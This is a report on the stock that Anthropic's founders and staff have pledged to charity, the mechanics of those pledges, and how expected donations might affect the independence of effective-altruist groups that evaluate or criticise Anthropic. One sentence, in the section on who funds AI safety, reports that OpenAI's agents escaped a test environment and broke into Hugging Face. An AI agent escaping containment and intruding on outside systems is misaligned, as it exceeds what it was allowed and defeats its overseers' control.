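# Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff and their effect on effective-altruist criticism of the company

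## Anthropic, effective altruism and the groups that judge the company

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. About half of the company's employees have also pledged shares to charity. Some of this money will probably go to nonprofits that test Anthropic's models, rate its safety promises or campaign against it. Many of those nonprofits have roots in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that several of the founders knew well long before they founded Anthropic.

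The worry is that people who hope for such donations will criticize Anthropic less, or that the donations will go to those who already do. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so as of December 2026 the worry is more about money people expect than money they have received.

### What effective altruism is

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It has its own funders, charities and online forum. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they think most effective.

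*My donation for 2009*, a guest post by Dario Amodei for the charity evaluator GiveWell, is a good example of the reasoning. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive and in 2010 a graduate student in physics, explained how he had decided where to give $10,000. GiveWell estimated that averting a death cost about $545 through VillageReach, which improves the delivery of childhood vaccines, and between $150 and $750 through Stop TB, which gives governments money for tuberculosis treatment. VillageReach saved infants, while Stop TB mainly saved adults. Amodei thought an adult's death was two or three times worse than an infant's, which made Stop TB the more cost-effective choice. He gave to VillageReach anyway, because he could follow each step from the delivery of a vaccine to the change in vaccination rates but could not see what happened after Stop TB gave drugs to governments.

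The movement has since taken on animal welfare and the dangers of AI. As Forlini describes, many adherents went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed both that AI could do enormous good and that it might destroy humanity. Other people with similar views staff the nonprofits that watch those companies. Nobody directs the movement, though the Centre for Effective Altruism supports it. The Centre's head, Zachary Robinson, pointed out in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has for years received much more money than AI. So a newly rich Anthropic engineer with EA sympathies may well donate only to bed nets, and not to anyone who comments on Anthropic.

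### Why outside judgement of Anthropic matters

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh other things besides profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before listing, describes a three-way balance between stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. On matters that go to stockholders as a whole, the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a company of their own.

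None of this gives the public direct control over Anthropic. Anthropic concedes in its own account of the trust that public benefit status lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. The trust is meant to fill that gap, but how well it can do so is doubtful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The company is more open about what could go wrong than one might expect in a prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted its warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

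Much of what Anthropic does about those risks is voluntary. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out how it manages severe risks as its models grow more capable, but the company can rewrite the policy, as it did in February 2026. California's SB 53 requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols, 404 Media reported. Outsiders can then see what a company has promised, but they still have to judge whether it is adequate. According to The Decoder, Amodei argued in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws are no longer enough and called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and automated AI research, and a government agency would be able to block a dangerous model.

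Until lawmakers set up something of the kind, most of the checking is left to whoever is willing to do it. Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic used its revised RSP to recommend that major developers commission independent bodies to review their safety claims, and required that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the revision, cautioned that many of his colleagues belong socially to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the sort of nonprofit that might do the reviewing. It is not clear that the condition would rule out a nonprofit that merely hopes for donations from Anthropic staff, since it owns no part of the company.

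### The ties between Anthropic and the movement

Karnofsky is the most important link. He co-founded GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned grantmaker, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. On their 2017 wedding website, the couple described themselves as "both excited about effective altruism", a line quoted in a hostile newsletter article, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026). Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help with safety strategy. The company did not announce the hire, which Fortune (2025) reported the following month.

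Dario Amodei found GiveWell in 2008 through a link on an economics blog, and wrote in the 2010 post that it was the most useful resource he had found for deciding where to donate. Karnofsky was one of the two people who asked him to write the post, and he and Amodei later shared a house. Amodei is also one of eight people named in conversation notes that GiveWell (2012) compiled and Coefficient Giving still hosts on its website.

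He has also signed the Giving What We Can pledge. So have Jack Clark, another co-founder, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early and was once married to MacAskill, Transformer reported. The same article cites a 2019 blog post by Ben Mann titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Transformer calls Mann a co-founder, though he is not one of the seven who made the 80% pledge. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Robinson, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust for some years and praised the company's leadership when Anthropic announced his departure.

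EA donors also invested in Anthropic early. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longstanding donor to work on AI risk, led the company's first major funding round. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in that round and in an earlier one. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the movement's best-known donor and later convicted of fraud, bought a stake through his cryptocurrency business. Moskovitz's investment is the awkward one here because he is also Coefficient Giving's biggest funder, so his money has helped pay for both Anthropic and many of the people who assess it.

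The founders describe a looser connection to the movement. Dario Amodei told a *New York Times* podcast in 2023 that he did not consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it" (quoted in Shultz). Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and said she thought the term was rather outdated. In the same article, Askell acknowledged that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but said that EA was "not a theme of the organization". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) sets these remarks beside a memo then circulating in the White House. The memo's author, a political adviser to President Trump, named Dario Amodei among the people who built the EA network and labelled the family connections "The Anthropic knot". In a later interview, Daniela Amodei made a better comparison, to people who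 overlap with a political ideology but have no political affiliation.

That last version fits the record reasonably well. The remark to *Wired* fits it badly, and a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, accused the company's leaders of dishonesty about it. The leaders have ordinary reasons to distance themselves from the movement. Bankman-Fried's fraud damaged its name, and by autumn 2026 the administration was using "effective altruism" as a term of abuse. But how the founders label themselves has little bearing on where the money goes. Transformer's reporter expected EA to have an outsized influence on employees' donations, and that could hold even if no executive used the term again. The ties don't all work in Anthropic's favour either. Some of its fiercest opponents come from the same movement, which is why there is EA criticism of Anthropic that donations could weaken.

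### Whose independence is at issue

From here on, "EA-funded group" means an organisation that gets a large part of its budget from donors or grantmakers with ties to effective altruism. A group can fit this definition without having received any money that came from Anthropic stock. The groups relevant here do different jobs, and the harm from going easy on Anthropic would differ from one group to another.

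Evaluators are the closest to auditors. The usual example is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and its findings are useful only if readers believe it would publish bad news. Policy groups try to shape the rules that companies will have to follow. The Center for AI Safety, for example, combines technical research with advocacy. A policy group might never praise Anthropic and still draft proposals that happen to suit it. The risk is plainer for campaigners such as PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of more powerful systems, including Anthropic's, and has no technical service to offer the company in exchange for goodwill.

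Grantmakers have influence over all of these groups because they help decide which of them can pay salaries. Coefficient Giving acknowledged in October 2025, shortly before it changed its name, that it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and it asked other funders to help correct its blind spots. Funders of journalism affect what the public hears about all the other groups. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Transformer disclosed this in its article on Anthropic's donors, along with gifts to Tarbell from two other people or bodies that the article mentions. Several of the facts above therefore come from an EA-funded group, and readers may want to allow for that, although most of them are easy to check elsewhere and few of them are favorable to the movement.

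### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about this money often mix three questions: whether a conflict of interest exists, whether it changes what people say, and whether it changes which groups survive. Each question involves a different kind of evidence.

A person or group has a conflict of interest when a stake in the outcome could affect their judgement, whether or not it does. Identifying one requires knowing only who expects money from whom and what they have to decide. Suppose an evaluator must say this winter whether Anthropic's latest risk report is sound, and its managers hope for gifts from Anthropic staff next spring. The evaluator has a conflict even if its verdict is scrupulous. Saying so does not accuse it of wrongdoing, though both critics and defenders of these groups tend to forget this.

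It is much harder to establish that a conflict of interest has changed what anyone says, because that requires comparing it with what they would have said otherwise. Mild comments about Anthropic prove little, since the speaker may be thinking of a grant or may honestly believe that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. Transformer observed that many of the organisations that monitor companies like Anthropic employ people who share a worldview with Anthropic's staff. A shared worldview would produce much agreement even without any money involved. A draft that someone softened before publication would be better evidence, as would a group excusing Anthropic for something it had condemned in OpenAI.

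Donations can also change which groups survive, even if no one changes what they write. Suppose there are two honest nonprofits, one that designs tests Anthropic finds useful and one that wants Anthropic to stop training new models. If donors who work at Anthropic find the test designers more persuasive, that group hires while the other lays staff off. After a few years the field as a whole sounds friendlier to the company, though every author wrote what they believed and a search for censored critics would find none. Amodei described a benign version of this in 2010, when he called his donation "a vote on what I want the philanthropic sector to look like" and hoped that VillageReach's success would teach other charities to care about execution.

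Transformer expected donors from Anthropic to favour evaluators, alignment researchers and people who write pragmatic governance proposals. It thought PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older nonprofit that is deeply pessimistic about advanced AI, were unlikely to receive much of the money. But it also expected groups that lobby for lighter regulation to miss out, so it was describing donors who would back their own view of AI safety, which does not always mean backing their employer.

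## How Anthropic shares become charitable donations

Nearly all of this money starts out as Anthropic stock, which nonprofits can't spend while someone else holds it. The stock becomes donations in four main ways: the founders' personal pledge, employees' pledges, the company's matching of employee donations, and the company's new Public Benefit Fund. The founders' pledge is the largest and the easiest to back out of.

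### The founders' pledge

Dario Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, arguing that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. He feared a concentration of wealth that would "break society". The other six founders who made the pledge are Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah.

The founders' pledge now looks slightly narrower than it did in January, when the press reported that they would give away 80% of their wealth. In the S-1, Anthropic said that each had pledged 80% of "their personal equity in Anthropic". The two amounts are probably about the same today. They could differ if a founder sells shares and buys something else, because it is unclear whether the proceeds would still count as equity in Anthropic.

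The seven founders together hold roughly 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Eighty percent of that, about 1.35 billion shares, is worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83, or about $16 billion per founder on average. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives the same $112 billion total. This assumes the founders still hold all 1.69 billion shares. The October version of the S-1 left blank how many shares each founder would sell in the offering.

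The founders choose when and to whom to give, and could use ordinary charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles. Almost nothing about their choices is public so far, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

Founders often keep stock because it carries votes, but Anthropic's founders have much less reason to. Their joint company holds one special Anthropic share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, and a founder stays in the joint company by keeping 2% of the Class A shares (ordinary voting shares) they had at the listing. Sataua points out that a founder could therefore give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how to cast the controlling vote.

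### Employee pledges and the company match

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its equity donation programme. For employees who joined by 2024, Anthropic adds three shares for every share they pledge, on up to half of their stock. For later hires, it adds one share for every share pledged, on up to a quarter. The co-founders get no match on their $112 billion.

Suppose an early employee has $10 million of stock and pledges half. The employee gives $5 million and Anthropic adds $15 million, so charity gets $20 million, twice what the employee owned. A later hire with the same $10 million who pledges a quarter gives $2.5 million, which Anthropic doubles to $5 million. If the later hire gave half, the match would still cover only the first $2.5 million, and charity would get $7.5 million, well under half of what it gets from the early employee's pledge.

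These amounts are in stock, so their value changes with the share price. If the shares lost a fifth of their value before the charity could sell them, the early employee's $20 million would become $16 million.

The overall sums depend heavily on when employees joined. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that TechCrunch estimated employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matches. If the match covers every pledged share, those figures imply that about $15 billion of the pledges earn three-for-one and $8 billion earn one-for-one. With matches included, pledges from early staff would then produce about $60 billion for charity, and pledges from later staff about $16 billion. Early staff would therefore account for nearly four-fifths of the total, even though the company has grown very quickly since they joined.

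Anthropic pays for the match in its own stock, which saves cash but leaves the other shareholders with a smaller share of the company. By TechCrunch's numbers, the match comes to around 560 million shares, or a little over 3% of the company. A company also has to record the stock it donates as an expense, which lowers its reported profit but uses no cash. In the example above, the early employee's pledge would produce an expense of about $15 million.

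In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg reported in early October that Anthropic had shown prospective investors figures that included a non-cash expense of this sort, and called it a "surprising glimpse" of the wealth about to reach nonprofits. Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund two weeks later, so the expense most likely came from the match. Investors could see the expense before they bought shares, and they still paid more than the price range Anthropic had first proposed.

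### Donor-advised funds and Class N shares

An employee who donates shares usually gives them to a donor-advised fund (DAF) rather than directly to a charity that will spend the money. A DAF is a charitable account. The donated assets legally belong to the charity that sponsors the account, and the donor recommends where and when to make grants. Pollard reports that Anthropic works with companies that offer DAFs, such as Daffy.

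The early employee in the example would first transfer $5 million of shares to the sponsoring charity and could not get them back. The company's $15 million of matching stock goes to charity as well. Once the sponsor is free to sell the shares, it can do so and keep the cash in the account. Months or years later, the employee might recommend a grant of $1 million to a malaria charity or to a group that tests AI models. The sponsor checks that the recipient qualifies and normally sends the money. Working nonprofits have none of the donation to spend until they receive a grant.

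US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year, but it sets no such minimum for DAFs, so donors can take their time making grants to charities. They also have no tax reason to hurry, because they can claim the deduction when they contribute the shares. Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, told Pollard that he expects people who work in AI to give faster than earlier generations did. He may be right, but his company sells these accounts. Grants from DAFs can also be anonymous, which makes it harder to establish who funds whom.

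The matching shares are Class N stock. According to Anthropic's S-1, Class N has the same economic rights as Class A but carries no vote except where the law requires one. It generally converts to Class A when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity gives up very little money by holding Class N, but it has almost no say in the company until it sells.

Some charities have given up their votes another way, through irrevocable proxies, which are standing permissions to vote someone else's shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two in the 33 documents attached to the S-1. They give Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the votes of charitable shareholders. Dina (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*, likewise reported that Amodei can vote shares that have gone to two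 charity funds. A charity in this position can sell its stock but can't use it to vote against management, so charities probably won't become a bloc of shareholders critical of the company.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026 and put 846.8 million shares into it, 5% of the company when shares promised but not yet issued are included. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. This is the largest single block of stock meant for charity outside the founders' pledge, and no individual donor is involved.

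The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company chose an LLC because it can switch between forms of giving more easily than a 501(c)(3), the usual legal form of a US charity. The company wrote that it might donate large sums to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Its main example was workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, in the US or abroad.

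The drawback of that flexibility is that an LLC, unlike a 501(c)(3), has no duty to use its assets for charitable purposes unless its own rules create one. So far Anthropic has moved shares to a company it owns, and no outside charity has received any. Other shareholders haven't really lost anything yet either, because they own the fund through Anthropic. Both will change when the fund starts to give. Anthropic says it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months, and those rules should show how hard it would be for a later board to take the shares back.

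The board may also add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, and Canelakes calculated that the first increase would then come at about $124.50 a share. If the shares reached that price and the board added the full 2%, the original stake would be worth about $105 billion and the new shares about $42 billion, together more than double the fund's value at the offer price. The next increase could come at $166 if Anthropic measures each rise against the original baseline, or at about $187 if each rise builds on the last.

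The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, so $124.50 isn't unrealistic, though they had dropped to $87.64 by 23 November. In any case, the board doesn't have to add the extra 2%. Anthropic has committed only to the 5%, which it has already acted on.

### When the shares can move

A lock-up is an agreement that stops existing shareholders from selling for a set time after a listing, so that they don't all sell at once. For most holders of Anthropic stock, it lasts up to 180 days from the prospectus of 18 November 2026. It will end by 17 May 2027, and could end sooner once Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The lock-up also covers gifts, so an employee who wanted to donate before it ends would have to find most of the money elsewhere. Sponsoring charities that already hold Anthropic stock probably have to wait too, because the lock-up applies to most holders and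 not only to staff.

The lock-up has fairly large exceptions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes the terms in the version of the S-1 that Anthropic filed on 10 November. Current and former employees, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers could sell up to 316 million shares from the first day of trading, capped at 10% of the group's locked-up stock. Those shares would be worth $26 billion at the offer price. Holders could sell further restricted shares 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus, between 15 December and 2 February, again with caps and conditions. So some Anthropic employees may already have cash to donate, even though they still can't sell most of their stock.

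The founders have the longest lock-up, which lasts 365 days, until 18 November 2027, unless it ends earlier after the results for the third quarter of 2027. They can release some of their shares around day 180. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable.

Even after those dates, the money may take time to arrive. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". New donors have to decide what they care about and whom to trust, many of them while working demanding jobs. A nonprofit takes a real risk if it hires people now on the assumption that Anthropic money will pay them by summer, but if it only wants to stay on good terms with future donors, it has reason to start immediately.

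### How far the promises bind

A gift of shares to a donor-advised fund is irrevocable. A donor who later loses interest in AI safety can recommend other causes but can't take the money back. The proxies over charities' shares show that some stock has already been irrevocably donated.

An employee's pledge is equally firm once the shares have been transferred. Before then, its force depends on the terms of the company's plan and on what the employee signed. TechCrunch's $23 billion is an estimate of pledges, some of which may not have reached a charity yet. The match can be no firmer than the gifts it follows, but it is part of a written plan that Anthropic filed with its S-1, and abandoning a plan that half its staff have joined would embarrass a listed company.

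The founders' pledges are not legally binding. Canelakes quotes the S-1 as calling them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not yet decided when they will give, how much, or to whom. A founder who backed out would face bad publicity and angry colleagues, but no court would make them donate, which is why some people have proposed making the pledges binding.

The best-known promise of this kind is the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started in 2010. Signatories promise to give away more than half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. This pledge isn't legally binding either. It is also hard to tell whether a living signatory has kept it, because someone who has given very little can always say the rest will come in their will. Large fortunes also tend to grow faster than their owners give them away. Someone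 who gives away 5% of a stake every year while the shares gain 10% gets richer each year without breaking the pledge.

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". This is an expert's impression rather than a count of who paid, but it is a reason not to treat the $112 billion as guaranteed. Soskis also thinks AI donors may act faster than earlier ones because they believe the technology is both extremely dangerous and enormously promising. The founders have said this about AI for years, so it would be odd for them to delay their giving until old age.

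The founders' pledge will be easier to check than most because it covers a portion of one company's stock, while the Giving Pledge covers a person's whole fortune. Directors and senior officers of listed US companies also have to report gifts of company shares, so outsiders should be able to see when at least some of the founders give. But the pledge has no deadline, so outsiders won't be able to say that a founder is late.

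### The totals at the November 2026 listing

Two headline figures circulated after the listing. The $112 billion figure covers only the founders, at the offer price of $83. TechCrunch's $156 billion figure covers the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the match, but not the founders. It uses a price of roughly $95, where the shares traded early on their first day. Adding the two gives $268 billion, which mixes two share prices and so isn't the correct total at any single price.

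The table converts TechCrunch's dollar estimates for the employees and the match into approximate share counts at $95 a share. Its percentages assume about 16.9 billion total shares, since the fund's 846.8 million shares were 5% of the company.

| Channel | Shares | Part of company | At $83 (offer price) | At $87.64 (23 November) | At $95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% pledge | 1.35 billion | 8.0% | $112 billion | $118 billion | $128 billion |
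| Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion | 5.0% | $70 billion | $74 billion | $80 billion |
| Employee pledges | 0.24 billion | 1.4% | $20 billion | $21 billion | $23 billion |
| Company match | 0.56 billion | 3.3% | $46 billion | $49 billion | $53 billion |
| All four | 3.0 billion | 17.7% | $248 billion | $262 billion | $284 billion |

Anthropic says the combined commitments amount to roughly 20% of its shares, which would be worth about $300 billion at the offering's $1.5 trillion valuation. Independent estimates are slightly lower, at just under 18%, or closer to 17% of that valuation. The gap may exist because TechCrunch underestimated employee pledges, or because Anthropic divided by a smaller number of shares, for instance by leaving out those it hasn't issued yet. The figures are close enough to suggest that nobody has made a serious mistake.

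Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, according to a figure Canelakes cites. The four channels together would equal about 40% of that, but the money would be paid out over many years and the total could shrink considerably in the meantime. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and fell by almost a tenth over the next two trading days.

Charities may also collect less than the full amount because the share price could fall when the lock-ups end. Three billion shares is about three times the 980 million sold in the offering, which was the largest on record. Charities that want cash will have to sell, and so will many employees who are not donating their stock. Jack Selby, an investor quoted by EconoTimes, warned that the end of the lock-ups could contribute to a wider fall in the market. If he is right, the shares will be worth least in the months when most people can first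 donate them.

Estimates from early 2026 are out of date because they relied on private valuations. On 26 October, Sataua valued the founders' pledge at $79.4 billion, based on a price of about $59 a share from the latest private funding round. Less than a month later, the same number of shares was worth $112 billion. In a May blog post, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the valuations of the leading US AI companies could add $37 billion a year to intended giving. That figure still circulates, but it isn't comparable with any of the totals here because it is annual and covers more than Anthropic.

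These totals exclude money that Anthropic gives as a company outside the fund. In November it pledged $50 million, through 2027, to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation for Bay Area nonprofits. The first $500,000 went to recipients including a food bank, a homeless shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying and dealing with AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to Claude Corps, a fellowship that places people early in their careers at nonprofits to help those organisations use AI. The $40 million it has given this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, is political spending rather than charity. All these sums are tiny compared with the value of the stock, but they can be spent without waiting for a lock-up to end.

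The totals also leave out early investors. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not personally profit from it, according to a spokesperson. They have not named the nonprofit or disclosed the size of the stake.

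## Who directs the money and how much could reach AI safety groups

Much of the pledged stock will probably go to charities that, like most, have no opinion about Anthropic. GiveWell is an obvious choice for donors with EA sympathies. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026), it reported $418 million in grants for 2025 and said it expected its grants to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026 and was working towards several times that.

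Animal welfare will probably get some of the money too. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's farm animal work, had been organising informal dinners at AI companies to discuss factory farming. Patel's campaign with the fundraising group FarmKind raised $2.3 million. That is a small sum compared with the Anthropic listing, but most of the company's staff couldn't yet sell their shares.

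There doesn't seem to be a public survey of where Anthropic's founders and staff intend to give, so an estimate of how much could reach AI safety groups has to start from what the field receives now.

### Who pays for AI safety now

Manifund, an online platform for funding AI safety projects, tracks the field's donors in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The 13 funders in the 1 November update gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

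| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
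| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million |

Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54% between the two years, even though its giving more than doubles. The 2026 total is probably a little too high, because Coefficient's $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics, and some money that one funder gave to another is counted twice. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is an estimate, and the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a LessWrong post by a donation adviser, uses a stricter count and puts the 2026 total at $1.6 billion, three-quarters of it from Coefficient.

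The funders in the table also overlap. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funder, put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn put in $34 million. Both also back Lightcone Commons. Both invested early in Anthropic, so more than half of this year's AI safety funding comes from people who once bought a stake in the company, although Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. They don't fund only what suits Anthropic; Tallinn's stated priorities, for example, include speed limits and off-switches for AI.

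Groups that examine AI companies depend heavily on this small set of donors. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes how OpenAI called in the nonprofit Redwood Research after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The $36m grant came from Coefficient. TNW argues that as AI fortunes replace older ones, budgets for checking AI companies will rise and fall with those companies' share prices, so a crash would cut them just when the checking mattered most. That is a fair worry about the next few years, but it doesn't describe 2026 very well, because most of the money still comes from Facebook fortunes.

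### The funds that Anthropic donors could use

Many Anthropic employees will want help choosing where to give, and several organisations are keen to provide it.

Coefficient runs funds for particular causes, including AI, that outside donors can join, and it seeks donors who will give more than $250,000 a year. It told Transformer that it had raised over $300 million from other donors for global health in recent years. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026), the money it directed from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, more than doubled in 2025. TNW reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told the news site Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

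Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors. It designs a giving strategy for each donor and recommends grants. This service is for people who give at least $1 million a year, while its private funds are open to donors giving at least $100,000. The $200 million in the table was a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down, though it still expects 2026 to be much bigger than 2025.

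The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries. Manifund reports that it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, so Transformer's March listing of Astralis among the likely beneficiaries of Anthropic employees' giving now looks wrong. Astralis is considering work on AI company oversight, so it could become one of critics' larger funding sources with no connection to Anthropic staff.

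Donors who want more control can pick projects on Manifund or give to one of its regrantors, people who choose grants on donors' behalf. Lightcone Commons, which asks for donors with a reasonable chance of giving $50,000 in a round, is a less obvious option for Anthropic staff because its fifteen evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think companies should stop building more powerful AI.

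Evidence on how much donors will rely on funds is thin. An adviser on animal welfare giving wrote on the EA Forum that most of the Anthropic staff they had heard from would rather defer to funds, because they lacked the time or expertise to choose charities. A few had asked what percentage to give to each cause. The adviser admitted that this preference was convenient for someone in their line of work, and staff who talk to advisers are presumably more likely to want advice.

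Berger expects less deference, at least to his own organisation. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 discussion in Asterisk, which Coefficient helps fund, he predicted that new donors would follow groups like Coefficient "well under 50 percent" of the time. That estimate included the OpenAI Foundation, which holds roughly half the expected money and makes its own decisions, so Anthropic donors could defer more often. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who took the other side of the discussion, thought donors had good reason to defer, because a fund like Coefficient's lets them give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff. In his experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want all three but can usually manage only two on their own.

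Coefficient supplies about 54% of the field's money today, so new donations would reduce its share if less than that proportion went through it. But sending the money to a rival fund would spread the decisions among only a few more people. By Manifund's count, Coefficient has 43 grant staff on its AI teams and Longview has ten people in its AI programme. If several hundred employees each choose for themselves, a group that most of them dislike may still find a few backers, whereas if they all use the same fund, the group has to persuade that fund's staff to get any of the money.

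### How much could arrive

*Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* gives the most explicit public estimate of how much could go to AI safety. It guesses that founders own 10% of the company and will spend 17% of that on good AI safety work, while staff own 24% and will spend 14% of theirs. With a smaller amount from early investors, the total is about 7% of Anthropic, or roughly $100 billion at the offer price.

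That figure is almost certainly too high. The post assumes that staff have pledged 65% of their stock, which would be nearly 16% of the company. The estimates made at the listing put employee pledges and the company match together at under 5% of the company. The post describes its numbers as quick guesses that readers should not defer to. Its guess about how donors will divide their money is more useful. For both founders and staff, it implies that about a fifth of the pledged stock will go to AI safety work that the author thinks is good.

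The cases below are for 2028, the first full year after the founders' lock-up ends. They leave out early investors and the Public Benefit Fund, which has announced no plans to fund AI safety.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | half the $83 offer price | $83 | $83 |
| Stock counted | employee pledges and match, $33 billion | those plus the founders' pledge, $178 billion | the same $178 billion |
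| Part that reaches working charities in the year | 1.5% | 3% | 10% |
| Part of that for AI safety | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| **New money for AI safety** | **$50 million** | **$1.1 billion** | **$7.1 billion** |
| If a quarter goes to groups that judge AI companies | $12 million | $270 million | $1.8 billion |

The low payout rate, 1.5% a year, is the top of the 1% to 1.5% range that Reich gives for past waves of wealthy donors. The high rate is Nan Ransohoff's assumption for AI donors, which Berger told Asterisk was "not a crazy assumption". The middle rate is closer to the low one because the founders will only recently have become free to sell. The 10% and 40% shares for AI safety are judgement calls. A 10% share would fit donors who mostly choose global health and animal causes, and a 40% share would fit donors who give to causes related to their work.

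The last row is the least certain. Most AI safety money pays for technical research, computer security and training people to enter the field. In 2025, Coefficient committed $351 million to those three areas and its public AI grants totaled $409 million, though the two totals don't cover exactly the same grants. Some technical groups also judge companies, as Redwood did, so a quarter is only a rough estimate. Donor-advised funds can't support candidates and rarely pay for lobbying, so a campaign for stricter laws will have more trouble getting money from them than a research lab will. Anthropic employees who want to influence elections give their own cash, and Transformer traced $401,250 of it to four candidates by March.

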